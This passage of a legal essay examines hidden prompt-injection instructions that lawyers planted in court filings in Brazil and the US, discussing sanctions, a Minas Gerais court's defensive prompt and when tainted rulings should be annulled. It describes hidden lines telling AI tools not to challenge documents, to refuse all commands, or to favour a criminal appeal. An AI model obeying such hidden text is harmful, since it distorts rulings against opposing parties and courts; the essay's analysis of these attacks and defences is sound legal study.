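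Elliott's conduct undermined the defence that the hidden text was an audit of the court, because he reported nothing to the court and kept hiding text after it had found the first instruction. Spader wrote that Elliott could have raised the use of AI in plain, visible words, and treated the hiding as evidence of a malicious purpose. Someone who plants a harmless marker and promptly reports it, as security researchers do, deserves more sympathy. But even an honest tester should not experiment on a live case without permission, because the opponent has not agreed to the risk.

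O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the Parauapebas lawyers said the line concerned the written defence, which lawyers draft, not judges, and that they were trying to "protect the client from AI itself". TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that the judge found an "unequivocal" intention to affect either the opponent's AI or the court's. The lawyers have a point about the target, because the line's wording is much better evidence of an intention to affect the opponent's AI than the court's.

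It remains a poor defence. If the line had worked, the opponent would have filed a weak answer, and the judge would have decided the case on facts that nobody had properly disputed. Spader also held that it did not matter whose tool read the text. Protecting a client from AI also does not explain why the lawyers told the AI not to challenge their documents.

That explanation would fit the Supreme Court case better. The hidden line was an instruction for a GPT model to refuse all commands, and a tool that followed it might have produced nothing, leaving a person to read the petition. But a lawyer who wants a human reader can ask for one openly. The court's technical staff classed the line as a possible attempt to bypass security or override the system's instructions, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026).

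**The lawyer claims not to have known.** The lawyer in that case said he had filed a text that another lawyer had written, but Moraes rejected this. According to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, Luanna de Sousa Alves, one of the two lawyers fined in Parauapebas, said that she was a former partner of the other, worked only on civil and social security cases, and had no access to the file before the ruling. She is jointly liable for the fine.

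Signing a document makes a lawyer responsible for checking it, but does not prove that the lawyer knew about an instruction hidden in it. CIJMG calls prompt injection inherently intentional, which is true of whoever writes the instruction but not necessarily of everyone who signs or copies the document. Spader relied on this difference in intent to distinguish Elliott's conduct from *Tov Realty LLC v. Suarez*, in which Connecticut's Supreme Court punished a lawyer over citations that AI had fabricated. A lawyer who unknowingly files a hidden instruction should face, at most, a penalty for carelessness.

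### What the accused is owed

Before punishing anyone, a court should establish that the text was in the file when it arrived, that it was an instruction to AI, and that the accused knew about it. The original file can settle the first point. Reading the passage usually settles the second and removes most false alarms. Knowledge is harder to prove, and the evidence may have to come from drafts, emails, or the history of a template shared by several lawyers.

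Spader's order to Elliott was a good model because it left the result open. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, Spader asked him whether the conduct had occurred, whether it broke the rules, and whether the court should impose sanctions. But the hearing took place only four days later. That may be enough time for someone to explain what he typed himself, but a lawyer who suspects the text came from an old template would need more time and perhaps an expert's help.

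The question CIJMG recommends needs more detail to be fair. If a judge asks only whether a petition contains a hidden prompt, a lawyer who copied one unknowingly will answer no and then look like a liar. The judge should show the lawyer the passage and provide the original file.

Bar associations have acted faster than this. Two days after the ruling, the Pará bar suspended the two Parauapebas lawyers for 30 days, citing the seriousness of the facts and the national attention, O Liberal reports. The Rondônia bar, also citing the public reaction, suspended a lawyer on its own initiative before the court's formal notice had arrived, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). That suspension was subject to confirmation by the bar's council.

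Suspending a lawyer immediately makes sense if the lawyer is likely to do it again, but publicity is not evidence of that. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported in October that the Parauapebas lawyers disputed the punishment and hoped to have it reversed. Winning on appeal would not give them back the 30 days of their suspension.

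### The penalty clause in the Minas Gerais prompt

CIJMG tells judges never to let AI assess facts, weigh evidence or decide the merits. Yet its model defensive prompt tells the AI to do much of this when it finds a command from a party. The AI must add a separate section to the draft ruling that explains what happened and finds the party guilty of an affront to the dignity of justice. It must also set the fine at the legal maximum and order letters to the bar and to prosecutors.

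CIJMG could reply that the prohibition concerns the merits of the lawsuit, not side issues like the penalty, and that the judge reviews the draft anyway. But someone accused of fraud has as much at stake as the parties in many lawsuits. The AI would have to decide whether a passage is an instruction, who is responsible and whether the law applies. Brazil's national rules treat such conclusions as high-risk, so a judge who pastes this prompt into an outside chatbot may be breaking them.

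The clause also conflicts with CIJMG's own advice to question the party first, since it has the AI write the conviction before anyone has asked for an explanation. It always sets the fine at the maximum, which would have doubled the Parauapebas fine to about R$168,500. It also applies the punishment to the party, even if the party's lawyer wrote the line without the client's knowledge.

A draft that already contains a guilty finding and the maximum fine can anchor the judge's decision. A party who filed a document in good faith could also suffer if someone else had planted the command in it.

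The advice has already spread to Acre, whose state court adopted the Minas Gerais note in July, as the title of TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) indicates. Courts should keep the first half of the prompt, which asks the AI to report where a command appears and who filed it, and delete the second half. The AI could instead stop work and, if the judge asks, draft a neutral order that quotes the passage and invites an explanation.

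### The annulled conviction in Chubut

In October 2025, a criminal appeals court in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge's judgment contained a leftover reply from a chatbot. The reply offered a revised version of one section, ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges held that a judge cannot delegate the decision to software and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

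The leftover sentence proved that AI had written or edited part of the judgment, but not that AI had chosen the verdict. The sentence offered a revised section, which suggests that there was an earlier version, and the judge may have written that version himself. The annulment therefore did not depend on showing that the verdict was wrong or that AI had caused it.

Ordering a retrial is defensible in a criminal case. A person facing prison has a right to a decision by a judge, and the court could not tell from the text who had done the reasoning. But a new trial is expensive, witnesses may have to testify again, and their memories may have faded. If the judge can show notes or an earlier draft written without AI, an appeal court should consider that evidence before ordering a retrial.

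An appeal court can also choose a narrower remedy. In Georgia, Hannah Payne won a new ruling on her motion, but her murder conviction stayed in place. In the Mississippi schools case, the appeal judges objected that Judge Wingate never justified his order without its false facts. Their objection suggests a useful test, in which an appeal court removes the tainted material and asks whether the remaining reasons still support the result.

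A party unhappy with an AI-drafted ruling usually has to appeal, because suing the judge is unlikely to work. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that someone sued an American state judge for allegedly letting AI write her whole judgment, and that a federal court held she was immune.

### Automatic annulment or proof of an effect?

Annulling every ruling affected by hidden text or undisclosed AI drafting would be a simple rule. Nobody would need the court's logs, and judges would have a strong reason to screen filings and disclose their use of AI. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, argue that a court's failure to detect an injection violates Brazil's national AI resolution. If every such violation voided the ruling, annulment would be close to automatic.

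However, a litigant who expected to lose could exploit such a rule by hiding an instruction in a filing and, after losing, pointing it out to get a second chance. Under it, Elliott would have been entitled to a new decision on his motion even though the judge had read it on paper. A court could prevent this by denying the remedy to whoever hid the text, but it would often have to prove who that was.

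Annulling every ruling with undisclosed AI drafting would be even more disruptive in Brazil, where the STJ alone drafts many decisions with AI and judges may choose whether to mention it. It would punish the winning parties for a judge's choice not to disclose AI use, which the rules allow.

A rule that requires an effect on the outcome avoids these problems, and Sagin takes a similar approach. He writes that relevant manipulation of a decision would raise the question of annulment under article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires judges to give adequate reasons. However, the party who needs proof of that effect rarely has it. Only the court knows whether its AI read the filing, and the judge may not know how a summary shaped the decision.

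The table compares the two rules. In its last column, the party who complains has to prove the effect:

| Situation | Automatic annulment | Proof of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott hid an instruction, but the judge read a printout | Elliott gets a new decision | The decision stands |
| Alder hid a line, and the ruling ignores Brook's limitation defence | Brook gets a new decision | Brook must show that the line or the omission affected the result |
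| The Chubut judgment contained a chatbot's reply | The conviction falls | The conviction may stand if the judge had decided the case himself |
| The winner hid an instruction, and the court kept no records | The loser gets a new decision | The ruling probably stands, because the loser cannot prove anything |

The last case is the main reason not to leave the whole burden with the party. If a ruling always stands when records are missing, courts have a reason not to keep them.

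### What a party should have to prove

A better rule would divide the burden of proof between the party appealing and the court. The party would first have to show that the opponent's filing contained a hidden instruction and that the ruling has a flaw the instruction could have caused. The court would then have to disclose whether its AI had processed the filing and let an appeal court examine the records. If the court had no records and could not show that its AI never received the filing, the appeal court would presume that the instruction affected the ruling.

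Brook could meet its part of this test without access to the court's computers. Its lawyer could copy the text of Alder's motion into a plain document to reveal the white line. Sagin advises lawyers to preserve the original file without converting it and to ask the court for an expert examination. Brook would then point out that its answer raised a limitation defence that the ruling doesn't mention.

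If the same version of the tool still exists, the appeal court could also order the repeated test described earlier, with and without the hidden line. A large difference would support Brook only if the tool had read Alder's motion in the first place.

The losing party often won't need to prove manipulation. A ruling that ignores a potentially decisive defence is flawed whatever the cause. Similarly, the Georgia Court of Appeals could set aside the order in *Shahid* without finding out who had inserted the false cases. Proof of manipulation matters more when the flaw is harder to identify, such as a summary that made one witness sound less believable. It can also justify reopening a case after the normal deadline for an appeal, since the losing party had no fair chance to discover the hidden text earlier.

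The remedy should match the damage. A judge can correct a false citation that played no part in the reasoning. If the ruling missed an argument, the judge should hear both sides on it and decide again, working from the original filings rather than the old summary. Annulling the ruling and assigning a new judge is appropriate when nobody can tell whether the first judge decided the case, or when that judge has already defended the faulty ruling.

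Criminal cases need an exception. Estado de Minas reports that in September, another STJ panel found a hidden command for AI to interpret a criminal appeal in the defence's favour. If such a command had helped secure an acquittal, many legal systems would make it difficult or impossible to retry the defendant. The court could still punish the lawyer, but might have to let the acquittal stand.

In civil cases, the person who hid the instruction should pay for the repeated work. Article 81 already lets Brazilian judges order a bad-faith litigant to cover the opponent's losses and legal fees. A fine paid to the government, like the one in Parauapebas, would not compensate Brook for the months it spent overturning the ruling Alder manipulated.
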